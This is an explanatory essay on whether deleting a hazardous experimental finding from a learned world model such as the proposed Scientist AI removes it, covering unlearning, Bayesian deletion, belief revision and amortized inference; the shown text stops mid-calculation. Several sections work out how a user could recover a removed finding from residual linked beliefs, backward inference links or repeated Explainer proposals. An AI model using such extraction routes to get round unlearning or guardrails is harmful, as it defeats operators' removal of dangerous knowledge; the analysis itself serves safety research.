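# How one dangerous finding spreads through the linked beliefs of a learned world model, and whether deleting the record removes it

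## What the question is, and where a finding can be stored

A scientific AI learns from experimental data and estimates how likely various claims about the world are. The learned part that makes these estimates is its world model. Because the claims depend on one another, a new experimental result rarely changes the probability of only one. If the result is hazardous because it shows how to cause harm, the people who run the system may want to remove it. They can easily delete the file that reports the result, but it is much less clear whether this also removes the result from everything the system worked out from the file.

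Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment on some defence, whether a lock, a coating or a spam filter. The result supports hypothesis H, that a certain mechanism makes the defence fail. The finding is that H is probably true, and the record is the entry in the system's dataset that reports it. The system trains on the record, its operators then decide that H is too dangerous to keep, and someone deletes the record. Can a user still get H out of the system?

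### The Scientist AI design

The answer depends on how the system works, and the Scientist AI is a design detailed enough to reason about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. It explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) formally defined it in terms of a dataset, a Predictor and an Explainer.

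The dataset consists of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A preparation step labels each statement before training. Direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts only as evidence that somebody made a claim, with the source and date attached. For example, the preparation step records the laboratory's own reading as a fact, but records a news story about it as "this outlet reported that the defence failed".

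The Predictor is a neural network that takes a question $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a probability. Training pushes it toward the posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs once all the data count:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, which would favour short explanations over long ones, and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records. The training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. So every well-posed question has one right answer given the data. Removing a record from $D_n$ can change that answer, but it does not change a network that has already been trained.

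The Explainer is a second learned component. Given a question, it proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each of them is. The system can therefore answer in two ways, either with the Predictor's immediate output or by averaging over the Explainer's statements. The two agree when they satisfy what *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies as the law of total probability. Let $F$ be "a second defence, built like the first, fails", and let the Explainer's statements be "H is true" and "H is false", the latter written $\neg H$. The law then requires:

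$$P(F) = P(H)\,P(F \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(F \mid \neg H)$$

The right-hand side weights the chance of failure in each case by the probability of that case. Editing only the immediate answer about the second defence leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The slower route would still give the old answer, and the gap between the two answers would show where the edit was made.

Before releasing an answer, the system can run a guardrail check, in which the Predictor estimates whether the release would raise the odds of some specified harm past a threshold. If so, the system withholds the answer, but the finding stays in the system. The formal safety argument doesn't help much here either. Bengio and colleagues (2026) aim to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would itself steer events toward harm, and they leave people's misuse of an honest Predictor out of scope. In *The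 Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the organisation building the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues concede that it "could still be misused" and that access will need restrictions. They are optimistic about a public interface where users may ask only for facts, not what some expert would do in their place, and where a second copy of the system filters out dangerous questions. But honesty is part of the problem with a hazardous finding, because a Predictor that works as intended gives the best available estimate of H when asked about it.

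The full system is still being built, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the labelling step but no finished algorithm. Most of the relevant experiments therefore use ordinary language models. These models learn by predicting text and are not trained to make the two routes to an answer agree, so a new finding probably spreads through them less evenly than through an ideal Predictor.

### Where the finding can sit

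Once the system has trained on the record, H can be in six places.

- The record itself. There may be several: the measurement, an article about it, a later review that cites the article. When a record reports that somebody claimed H, the Explainer has to include "H is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. One forgotten review is enough to keep the hypothesis in play.
- The hypotheses, meaning H and its rivals. Evidence for H usually counts against other explanations of why the defence fails, so an oddly low probability for a rival is also information about H.
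- Linked beliefs, whose probabilities change when the system learns the finding. The belief about the second defence is one. Another might concern an old, puzzling failure that H now explains. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of spread and rely on it: fixing one factual variable, they write, "propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset". How far each belief moves is a matter of calculation.
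- The weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that hold what the network has learned.
- Stored inference shortcuts. Working out a probability by going through every possible explanation takes far too long, so Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train a network that does most of the work in advance and then answers at once. The technical name is amortized inference. Such a network can learn to answer "will the second defence fail?" without going through H at all. The Explainer may pick up a shortcut of its own, and propose the mechanism whenever a question concerns this sort of defence.
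- Data and experiments produced later. In the 2025 proposal the world model generates synthetic training data for the question-answering network. It also guides research: current theories determine which experiments look informative, people run them, and the results join the dataset. After H, a laboratory would probably run more experiments on the mechanism, and each one leaves a record.

This list includes both storage places and their contents. In a trained network, hypotheses, linked beliefs and shortcuts are all descriptions of what the weights do, not separate files. They are listed separately because a change to the weights can correct one and miss another. Memory of past conversations would be a seventh place, but the Predictor is designed to keep nothing from one query to the next. Results that come in after deployment can enter the system only as part of a larger dataset for a later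 training run. The finding therefore gets into this system only through training or through what a user types into the question.

### Ways of changing a trained model

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Model editing changes one fact through a targeted change to the weights. Unlearning covers any method that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of unlearning as a system that neither shows nor retains the knowledge in a chosen set of examples and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks. The second requirement is hard to apply to H, because it is unclear whether the estimate for the second defence counts as an unrelated task or should return to its value before the experiment.

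Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can delete a fact from a model as one deletes a row from a database, because no identifiable part of the weights holds a single training example. Developers can instead remove the record from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for models of today's size because it throws away all the earlier training.

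Most methods for generative models only suppress information, making an unwanted output less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone. Suppression can involve further training, model editing, or a filter outside the model that blocks certain answers. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to recognise content to block it, so the system as a whole still contains the information even if the model does not. A search for H would therefore need to include any filter built to block it.

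### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition strict enough to tell removed information from hidden information. Imagine two worlds that differ in one respect. In one the experiment supported H, and in the other it came out the other way. In each world somebody trains a model on the result and then applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the finding, the weights it leaves behind give no clue as to which world they come from. In symbols:

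$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

$Y$ is the outcome of the experiment, treated as unknown. $\theta$ is the weights after training, which depend on $Y$, because the model learned the result, and on chance, such as the order of the training examples. $U$ is the unlearning process, so $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. After successful unlearning, the weights may still differ between worlds with different outcomes, but only by chance. Deeb and Roger use the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. After the date is successfully unlearned, the weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949.

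This catches failures that a check of the model's answers would miss. If a method trains the model to deny whatever the experiment showed, the model gives the wrong answer every time, but all the information is still there because anyone who knows the method can reverse the answer. A model that has only become less likely to discuss H also fails. Deeb and Roger test for such hidden facts by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and checking whether others come back.

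They restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, and a scientific finding often falls outside that restriction. Other evidence usually bears on H. Even a model that never saw the experiment would then contain some information about how it came out, and the mutual information would not be zero. One way round this is to count only what the weights add to the remaining data, $R$. The chain rule of information theory splits the total accordingly:

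$$I(U(\theta),R\,;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(U(\theta);Y \mid R)$$

The left side is everything the weights and the remaining data together reveal about the result. The first term on the right is what the remaining data reveal alone, and the second is what the weights add.

### Traces and re-derivations

That second term measures a trace, information that stays in the system because the system once learned the finding. The first term sets the limit for re-derivation, which is reaching H again from other knowledge, with no trace of the first discovery. A better unlearning method can shrink a trace, but it can reduce re-derivation only by also removing other knowledge, some of it useful. The alternative is to restrict who may query the system. A model trained from scratch without the finding can serve as a control. Anything it can work out about H is re-derivation, and anything more that the unlearned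 model can produce is evidence of a trace.

Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which excluded information can be recovered from the remaining data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something that resembles him because the set includes people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World. Recovery is easy here because the photographs show the character. Barez and colleagues make the stronger claim that models may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge they kept. This is plausible, but the claim comes from an overview of open problems and rests more on argument than on measurement.

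The two can be hard to tell apart. If H has led the laboratory to run twenty further experiments on the mechanism, the remaining data include records that would not exist without the finding. A model retrained from scratch on those data would arrive at H, and this would look like re-derivation even though it depends on the first discovery. A clean control needs the data that would exist if nobody had found H.

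Mutual information also doesn't measure the effort needed to work out a finding. Some findings can be calculated from data already at hand, but the calculation would take years. For these, the second term is zero whatever the weights contain, even though weights that contain the answer would save a user those years. The problem is smaller for the results of real experiments, which people usually run because they cannot calculate the outcome.

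### The bare conclusion and the detail needed to act

"H is likely" is a bare conclusion. To act on it, somebody would also need to know the conditions and settings under which the mechanism operates. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. Eight settings with ten equally plausible values each allow a hundred million combinations, or about 27 bits, and nobody will guess the right one. Such detail fits Deeb and Roger's definition well. The bare conclusion may fit it badly, because other evidence often favours one answer about H before anyone runs the experiment. Having only two possible answers doesn't rule it out, since the World Health Organization example also has two.

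The conclusion and the detail probably spread differently as well. Whether the second defence fails depends on whether H is true, and much less on the exact settings the laboratory used. So linked beliefs should mostly contain the conclusion, while the detail should stay mostly in the record and in whatever parts of the weights memorised it. If that is right, removing the detail is still useful even if the operator misses some linked beliefs.

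How much the bare conclusion "H is likely" helps an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. It is of little use if the hard part is carrying out the attack, but it may be most of the finding's value if the hard part is learning which of a hundred mechanisms is worth trying. Common tests do not settle which case applies. Bogen and colleagues note that safety evaluations of unlearning often rely on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Picking the right option from a list does not show an ability to use it.

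## How one result changes linked beliefs in a probabilistic model

In an ideal Predictor, arithmetic determines how far a finding spreads. The small example here uses invented numbers. H is still the hypothesis that a certain mechanism makes the first defence fail. E is the result the laboratory recorded. A is the claim that the second defence, built like the first, also fails (F in the earlier formula).

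Before the experiment the system gives H a probability of 0.05. E has probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.045}{0.0925} \approx 0.49$$

The calculation is quicker in odds. H starts at 1 to 19. E is 18 times as likely if H is true as if H is false, so the odds become 18 to 19. The experiment affects the system's belief in H only through this factor of 18.

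A, the claim that the second defence fails, has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 otherwise. By the law of total probability, its probability rises from 0.135 before the experiment (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) to about 0.44 afterwards. It more than triples even though nobody has tested the second defence.

### Reading the finding back from A

Now suppose that someone deletes the record and resets H to 0.05, but leaves A at 0.44. A reader who knows how A depends on H can turn the formula round:

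$$P(H) = \frac{0.44 - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1} \approx 0.49$$

That is the value the operator tried to remove. A reader who also knows that H started at 0.05 can calculate the factor of 18 by comparing the odds before and after.

The reader needs the 0.8 and the 0.1, which are unlikely to be secret. They express general knowledge about how similar the two defences are, and a Predictor that accepts a context with each question is designed to give such conditional estimates. The starting value of H is harder to get. An older copy of the system would reveal it, even if that copy gave only the old value of A, because the reader could use the same formula to calculate 0.05 from 0.135. Without the starting value, the reader learns the system's current probability for H but can't tell whether it comes from an experiment or from long-standing background knowledge.

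Rounding also limits how precisely a reader can infer H. If the system reports A to the nearest percent, H must lie between 0.48 and 0.49. A weakly linked belief reveals much less about H. One with probability 0.15 under H and 0.10 otherwise moves only from 0.10 to 0.12, and after rounding, H could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, though several such beliefs together can narrow the range. Errors about the link also lead to errors in the estimate of H, so a reader who mistakes the 0.8 for 0.7 would put H at 0.57. If exactly one of four rival mechanisms is at work, three probabilities are unknown, and the reader needs three suitably different linked beliefs to infer them.

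The experiment's material, settings, instrument and date cannot be recovered from the updated probabilities of H and A. A factor of 18 could come from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, from 0.36 and 0.02, or from two independent experiments with factors of 6 and 3, and H and A would end up with the same probabilities in every case. This supports the earlier guess that linked beliefs mostly hold just the conclusion, at least where no other belief depends on the experimental details.

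### What limits the spread

The calculation used the same 0.8 and 0.1 before and after the experiment. That is correct only if A and E are conditionally independent given H. This means that once we know whether H is true, E gives no further information about A, so $P(A \mid H, E) = P(A \mid H)$, and likewise when H is false. The experiment then affects our belief about the second defence only by changing the probability of H.

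A belief that is equally probable with and without H does not change. Any other belief changes by the shift in H multiplied by the difference between the belief's probabilities with and without H, which is 0.7 for A. Suppose C, "the maker recalls the second defence", has probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false, and depends on H only through A. The experiment then shifts H by 0.436, A by 0.306 and C by 0.092. Because the multiplier is never greater than one, the effect usually shrinks along a chain, and it shrinks slowly where the links are close to certain.

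Conditional independence is an assumption about the world that can be false. The same test might show that the laboratory's instrument is more reliable than people thought, which would raise the probability of every other result obtained with it. An operator who traced only the consequences of H would miss those changes.

Information theory has a general version of this limit, the data-processing inequality. If E bears on A only through H, then

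$$I(E;A) \le I(E;H)$$

where $I$ is again mutual information. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the information that H and A jointly carry about E equals $I(E;H) + I(E;A \mid H)$, and it also equals $I(E;A) + I(E;H \mid A)$. Conditional independence makes the second term of the first sum zero, and mutual information is never negative, so $I(E;A)$ cannot exceed $I(E;H)$. In the example, the truth about H carries about 0.15 bits about the experiment's outcome and the truth about A carries about 0.04.

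These figures are less reassuring than they look, because they concern whether the second defence really fails, while the system stores an estimate of that. If the experiment had gone the other way, H would have dropped to about 0.006 and A to about 0.10 instead of 0.44. Anyone who knows the two possible values of A and can read the stored one can therefore tell which outcome occurred. This is consistent with the inequality, which only rules out the estimate for A containing more information about the outcome than the estimate for H. Here the two contain the same amount, because each can be calculated from the other. Information is lost only at irreversible steps, such as rounding or noise in training.

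The inequality is more helpful when applied to the weights. A model's answers without outside help depend on its weights, so they cannot contain more information about the result than the weights do. If the weights meet Deeb and Roger's standard and contain no information about the result, no set of questions will reveal it.

### Dividing the evidence back out

An exact Bayesian system that keeps its evidence separate can undo the update completely. It divides the odds of 18 to 19 by 18, which returns H to 0.05, and recalculates A as 0.135. Every other belief it derives from H also returns to its earlier value.

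Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, prove that this is the best possible deletion. They define a loss that compares the information coming out of a deletion with the information going in, and they show that only one distribution brings it to zero, namely the posterior based on the remaining data alone. The rule is

$$P(h \mid D_{\text{rest}}) \propto \frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(E \mid h, D_{\text{rest}})}$$

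Here $h$ is each hypothesis in turn, $D$ is all the data and $D_{\text{rest}}$ is the data without E. The sign $\propto$ means the results need rescaling to add up to one. In the example, 0.4865 divided by 0.9 is 0.54 for H, and 0.5135 divided by 0.05 is 10.27 for its negation. After rescaling, the probability of H without E is 5%.

The denominator depends on the remaining data. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (2020) gives a simpler formula that assumes the erased and remaining data are independent given the hypothesis. As Montcho and colleagues point out, this assumption simplifies the division, but the principle doesn't require it. The assumption fails whenever one record repeats another. Suppose a news outlet reports the laboratory's result with probability 0.8 if E occurred, and mistakenly reports it with probability 0.02 if E did not. Given the article, E is only about 1.5 times as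 likely if H is true than if it is false, compared with 18 times without the article. Exact deletion of E leaves the probability of H at about 0.39, because the article is still evidence for H. Dividing by 18 would return the 0.05 that the operator wants, but the remaining data do not support that figure, and retraining on them would bring the probability back to 0.39.

A conclusive result is harder to undo than a suggestive one. If E could not happen without H, then observing E raises the probability of H to 1 and lowers the probability of its negation to 0, and reversing the update means dividing zero by zero. The theorem of Montcho and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the erased data to have non-zero probability under every hypothesis that the deletion restores. To undo the update, the operator would need to have stored the old probabilities or would have to recompute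 them from the prior and the remaining data.

Deleting something that the system never learned also causes problems. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) shows this for linear regression. Dividing out an unobserved data point produces a posterior with no sensible interpretation, and if the point is far enough from the rest, the result is not a probability distribution. In the example, a second operator who divides by 18 again would push H down to 0.003. Although that number looks harmless, it is well below the starting value, and anyone who knows the starting value might infer that somebody removed evidence for H.

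The division also requires knowing the factor, so the system must keep some description of the finding until it is deleted. Even a perfect deletion leaves the 0.9 and the 0.05 in place. The system would still predict that this experiment has a 9% chance of giving E, and that a positive result would greatly change the probability of H. A user with a laboratory could run the experiment again and re-derive the finding without any trace of the deleted record.

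The division is simple when the unknowns take a few discrete values, as H does. An ordinary trained neural network usually has one setting of a huge number of continuous weights and no record of how much each piece of evidence contributed to them, so it doesn't meet the basic condition and there is no factor to divide out.

### Systems that store their reasons

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, an early AI method for retracting beliefs, keeps a list of reasons for each belief and uses it to determine which beliefs to remove when a premise is removed. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Doyle describes each belief as a node that is either in or out, with no probabilities. Each reason lists the nodes that must be in, the nodes that must be out, and the conclusion that follows. A node may be in only if a non-circular chain of reasons leads to it from the premises.

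The example fits this form if H is accepted once E is in. E is a premise and the only reason for H, and H is the only reason for A. If E is deleted, H goes out, and then A does. The system can also restore beliefs that the finding displaced. If it held that the second defence is safe to use unless A is in, that belief went out when E was added and comes back when E is deleted. This is close to what an operator would want, since deleting the record also removes its consequences, which the system has kept track of.

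Doyle's rule is to keep a belief as long as one of its reasons survives. Suppose the maker of the second defence runs its own test, and the result is 20 times as likely if that defence fails as if it holds. With E gone, A stays in, as it should, and H stays out. From the maker's test alone, a probabilistic system would put A at about 0.76. It would also raise H from 0.05 to about 0.23, because a failure of the second defence is evidence for the mechanism. Truth maintenance would not raise H this way unless somebody had also entered A as a reason for H, because stored reasons, unlike probabilistic links, carry support in only one direction.

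If reasons are entered in both directions, then after E is deleted, and with no other test, A could support H while H supports A. Doyle's ban on circular support withdraws both beliefs. The numbers 0.49 and 0.44 can't reveal the problem, because they are fully consistent with each other whether or not any evidence for them remains.

The method works only for beliefs that the system stores explicitly, since it deletes a belief by deleting all its recorded reasons. Somebody must also keep those records. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that this takes far more work than it is worth, given how rarely a justification is withdrawn. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analysed how much work it takes, and that with simple reasons an update takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Updates can take much longer when reasons depend on the absence of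 another belief, with time growing exponentially in the worst case. Record-keeping is probably more worthwhile for a hazardous finding, because withdrawing one is rare but matters a lot.

People don't seem to revise their beliefs the way a truth maintenance system does. Doyle accepts psychological findings that people rarely remember why they believe something and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been completely discredited. A trained network is more like a person in this respect.

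The idea has returned for AI agents that keep written notes. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to memories in ordinary language, so that withdrawing one note also withdraws the notes built on it. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build systems can safely mark a derived file as out of date because they can rebuild it deterministically, but there is no such certainty when a language model rewrites a summary. In a scientific AI, these methods could be applied to the dataset and any stored conclusions, but they would not change the weights.

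Language models do not reliably follow Doyle's rule by themselves, even when all the evidence is in front of them. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to pick a winner under the rule that a candidate with priority wins, and otherwise the highest score wins. The models first named the right candidate every time. After the researchers withdrew the priority, the models were right 93.1% of the time when somebody else should now win, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate should still win on score. Writing out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. The models also tended to drop a conclusion along with its first reason in two sets of logic problems, but not in a fourth task, which involved tracking events over time.

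This error can look like successful removal of a finding. A model told to disregard E may also abandon A, and a check of its answers would then find no sign of the finding. But the model may have abandoned A without working out what the other evidence supports, and the withdrawn information was still in the conversation. The test therefore measures how models respond to an instruction, not what remains in their weights.

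### Stated beliefs and closed sets

A second tradition starts from the beliefs themselves, regardless of how they were acquired. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who developed it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). AGM represents a state of belief as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, which means the set contains everything that follows from it. Removing a sentence is called contraction. The usual method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), is to find the largest subsets that do not imply the unwanted sentence, select the best of them, and keep only the sentences that all the selected subsets share.

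Contraction is meant to remove as little as possible, which is awkward when a finding is hazardous because the conclusions drawn from it can remain. Suppose a closed set contains E, H, A, "if E then H" and "if H then A". Contracting by E requires only that E no longer follow. H and A do not imply E, so one of the largest permissible subsets keeps both. This is the logical counterpart of deleting the record and leaving A at 0.44.

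AGM does allow H and A to be removed, but logic alone doesn't determine whether they are. Gärdenfors proposed using entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how strongly the system should resist giving them up. Doyle repeats Gärdenfors's example of Oscar, who wears a hat when it rains. When the system gives up the belief that it is raining, whether it keeps "Oscar wears his hat" depends on whether "if it isn't raining, he wears it anyway" ranks above "if it isn't raining, he doesn't". In the laboratory example, the system gives up H only if it ranks "without E, H is false" above "without E, H is true". A ranking could encode all this, but somebody would have to rank these sentences correctly for every linked belief.

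The alternative is a belief base, a set of stated beliefs from which the rest follow. The difference matters because, as Gärdenfors (1992) explains in *Belief Revision*, a closed set has no markers to show which beliefs are basic and which are derived. If the base contains E, "if E then H" and "if H then A", deleting E also removes H and A, because they were held only as consequences of the base.

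The result then depends on which beliefs are in the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that a party will support a steel subsidy and that one of its members, Ms Smith, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the first, plus the rule that Smith will vote for the subsidy exactly if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Asking them about either belief before the news would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, a system that has saved A as a separate entry will keep it after E is removed, while a system that derives A from E each time will not. Asking about A beforehand would not show which kind of system it is.

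Closed sets have a further property that bears on the difference between a bare conclusion and the detail needed to act on it. The AGM theory includes a postulate called recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

$K$ is the original set, $K \div p$ is the set after $p$ is removed, and $+\,p$ means adding $p$ back along with all that follows from it. In words, removing a belief and then restoring it brings back everything. Let S state the exact settings at which the mechanism works. S implies H, so removing H means removing S too. But recovery requires S to return when H is restored, which is possible only if the remaining set still contains the sentence "if H is true, then S". An operator who checks for H and S would find neither, but a user who assumes H, which may be easy to guess, would get the settings.

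Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the field. In one counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. It would be odd for the reader to believe in the son and the daughter again, as recovery requires. Belief bases avoid this result. If the base contains S, and "if H then S" is only a consequence of S, then removing S removes both, and learning H again does not restore S.

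Even so, neither theory gives a complete test of removal. A successful contraction guarantees that the remaining beliefs do not imply H, but they can still make H much more likely than it was before the experiment, which would be a trace under the standard from information theory.

### Training that removes inconsistencies

A neural network has neither a list of reasons nor a set of stated beliefs, so how far a finding spreads through it depends on how it learns. Suppose training on the record has raised the probability of H to 0.49, but the probability of A is still 0.135. An ordinary language model can stay in that state indefinitely, because the texts it learns to predict often contradict one another.

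Bengio and colleagues describe the Scientist AI's training as driven by the removal of inconsistencies, so it would counteract this. With H at 0.49, the conditional probabilities imply that A should be 0.44, about 0.31 higher than it is. Training could raise A, lower H, or change the 0.8 and the 0.1. A is the easiest to change, because the record supports H and other data about such defences support the conditional probabilities. The same applies to every belief linked to H, including those that no document mentions together with the finding. A system trained for consistency should therefore spread a finding further than one that is not. This is an inference from the training objective, not an experimental result. Present language models lack that objective and show much weaker spread.

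The same pressure could work against a partial deletion. Suppose the operator edits H down to 0.05, leaves A at 0.44, and resumes training. As a rough illustration, assume that small training steps reduce the squared gap between A and the value that H implies, with the 0.8 and the 0.1 fixed and no other data involved. A falls to about 0.24, and H rises from 0.05 to about 0.19. With twenty linked beliefs like A, all left at 0.44, H rises to about 0.45, so training restores most of the finding from the linked beliefs, without the record.

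Real training would also include the remaining data, which would move the linked beliefs back. Once nothing in those data depends on E, the Scientist AI trains toward a posterior with H at 0.05 and A at 0.135. Enough further training should therefore fully reverse the changes that earlier training made to the linked beliefs. A short run might leave them somewhere in between, and Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how far a Predictor trained with limited computing power would be from the exact posterior.

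## Stored inference shortcuts, derived data and later experiments

Dividing out the evidence for a finding works only if the system then recalculates everything that depended on it. A system that uses amortized inference doesn't do this, because calculating each answer afresh takes too long. Bengio and colleagues gave an example in 2025. To infer from wet grass that it has rained, a system has to weigh snow, sleet and every other kind of weather, along with things the question leaves out, such as whether somebody turned on a sprinkler. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Amortization does most of this work during training and reuses it for all later questions.

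### How a network learns to skip the calculation

Developers start with a large set of practice questions. For each one the network gives a probability, a loss function measures how far it is from the probability that the data support, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the distance:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \operatorname{mean}_{x,y}\ \ell\big(Q_\phi(y \mid x),\ P(y \mid x, D)\big)$$

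Here $Q_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the network's answer to question $y$ in context $x$, $\phi$ is its weights, $D$ is the data, and $\ell$ is the penalty for being wrong. Calculating the exact target usually takes too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues favour methods that need only a quantity proportional to it, such as a theory's prior probability multiplied by how well the theory fits the data.

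Once training ends, the network answers a question in a single pass, and $D$ affects the answer only through its past effect on $\phi$. In the running example, the network has learned to answer "will the second defence fail?" with 0.44. Deleting the record of E changes the correct answer to 0.135, but the network keeps returning 0.44 until someone trains it on the new target.

Some shortcuts run backwards, from effects to causes. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that learn such backward links in advance and can then quickly find a likely explanation for an observation. In the example, a backward link would hold the probability of H given that the second defence fails. The correct value was 0.30 before the experiment and 0.88 after it. If the operator resets H to 0.05 and A to 0.135, the direct answers no longer reflect the experiment,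 but the backward link stays at 0.88 unless someone corrects it separately. A user can then get the 0.88 by telling the system that the second defence has failed. Since failure is eight times as likely with H as without it, the user can divide the odds behind 0.88 by eight to recover the 0.49 that the operator wanted to remove.

Stored answers can also be used to work out new ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people do this. They told 146 participants that an enemy was trying to bribe a hierarchy of officers. The general would defect with probability 0.5, and every other officer with probability 0.7 if their superior defected and 0.3 if their superior stayed loyal. Participants then judged who had defected in six situations. One situation posed a hard question that contained an easier one as a step.

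When people answered the easier question first, putting each person's own answer into the formula, errors included, partly predicted their answer to the hard question (correlation 0.28). When the easier question came later, there was no significant correlation (−0.11), and a control question of the same form showed none in either order. In a second, timed experiment (103 people), people also answered the hard question faster when the easier one came first. A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and the study doesn't show that neural networks combine stored answers in the same way. If they do, an operator can't find every affected answer by reviewing the questions users asked before the deletion, because an old answer may also affect answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

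### Synthetic data and the Explainer

In the 2025 proposal, the question-answering network, called the inference machine, could in principle learn entirely from synthetic data from the world model. Each example is a small piece of a causal theory, containing some statements, their truth values and the causal links between them.

With the probability of H at 0.49, H would be true in about half of the examples that mention it, compared with one in twenty before the experiment. The second defence would fail in about 440 of 1,000 examples about it, instead of 135. Anyone who counted those failures could usually infer the probability of H to within about 0.04. The examples need not mention the laboratory, the date or the measurement, so a search for copies of the record could miss all of them.

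A short finding can lead to a lot of such data. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, while playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many synthetic games as computing power allows. Similarly, H might be a single sentence in the world model and affect millions of training examples. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using synthetic data to build narrower models for individual sciences. If someone builds one before the operators decide that H is too dangerous, removing H from the parent system does not change the narrower model.

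Cleaning the world model may not be enough to correct even the world model itself. Most theories describe only part of the world, so judging how well one fits the data requires averaging over everything it omits. The plan allows the inference machine to do this averaging. If it does, an operator who corrects the world model but keeps the old inference machine would be assessing theories with a component that still assigns H a probability of about one half.

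The Explainer instead stores which statements are worth considering for a given question. Suppose H proved useful for many questions about defences of this kind, and the Explainer now proposes it for most of them. After a clean correction, the Predictor gives H a probability of only 0.05, and the numerical answers are right. But in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the system can return the proposed statements along with the number so that people can inspect the reasoning. A user would then see the same mechanism repeatedly, which may be enough for an attacker who lacks only the bare conclusion.

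Coming up with H may have been difficult. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with little more than an altimeter. The network can judge any theory it tries, but it may miss a good one it never tries. Deleting E lowers the estimate for H, but the network has still learned to try H. However, the plan is also to give the system all existing human theories as candidates, so if H was already one of them, proposing it would not be evidence that the system had seen E. The trace would be an unusually high rate of proposing H, which an operator could measure against an Explainer that never saw E.

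All of this follows from how the designers describe the system, and a finished version might store less than they describe. An operator could also discard the old synthetic examples, generate new ones from a corrected world model and retrain the components that learned from the old ones. This would replace the synthetic data but leave in place any real measurements that were made because of the finding.

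### Follow-up experiments

These measurements come from the research cycle, in which the system uses its current theories to help choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose a network called the experiment generator, which is more likely to pick an experiment the more its outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories (its expected information gain).

A finding changes these choices. Suppose a follow-up test gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.08 if it is false. When the probability of H is 0.05, the test has an expected information gain of about 0.10 bits, because the system already considers H unlikely. After E raises that probability to 0.49, the expected gain is about 0.43 bits. If the first experiment had come out the other way, the expected gain would have been about 0.01 bits. So the system is much more likely to propose the test after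 E than without it.

Suppose the laboratory runs the test and the result is positive, which multiplies the odds of H by 10. With both results in the dataset, H is at about 0.90. The operator now removes E cleanly, dividing the odds by 18 and updating everything that depends on H. The odds are then 10 to 19, so H is still at about 0.34, nearly seven times its starting value, and A is also at about 0.34. If the dataset also contains a second independent follow-up of the same strength, H is still at 0.84 after E is removed.

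The figure of 0.34 takes account of the test's result but not of the decision to run it. Suppose the laboratory would run the test with probability 0.6 after E and 0.03 otherwise, and let T be the fact that it ran the test. Then:

$$P(T \mid H) = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.543$$

$$P(T \mid \neg H) = 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.0585$$

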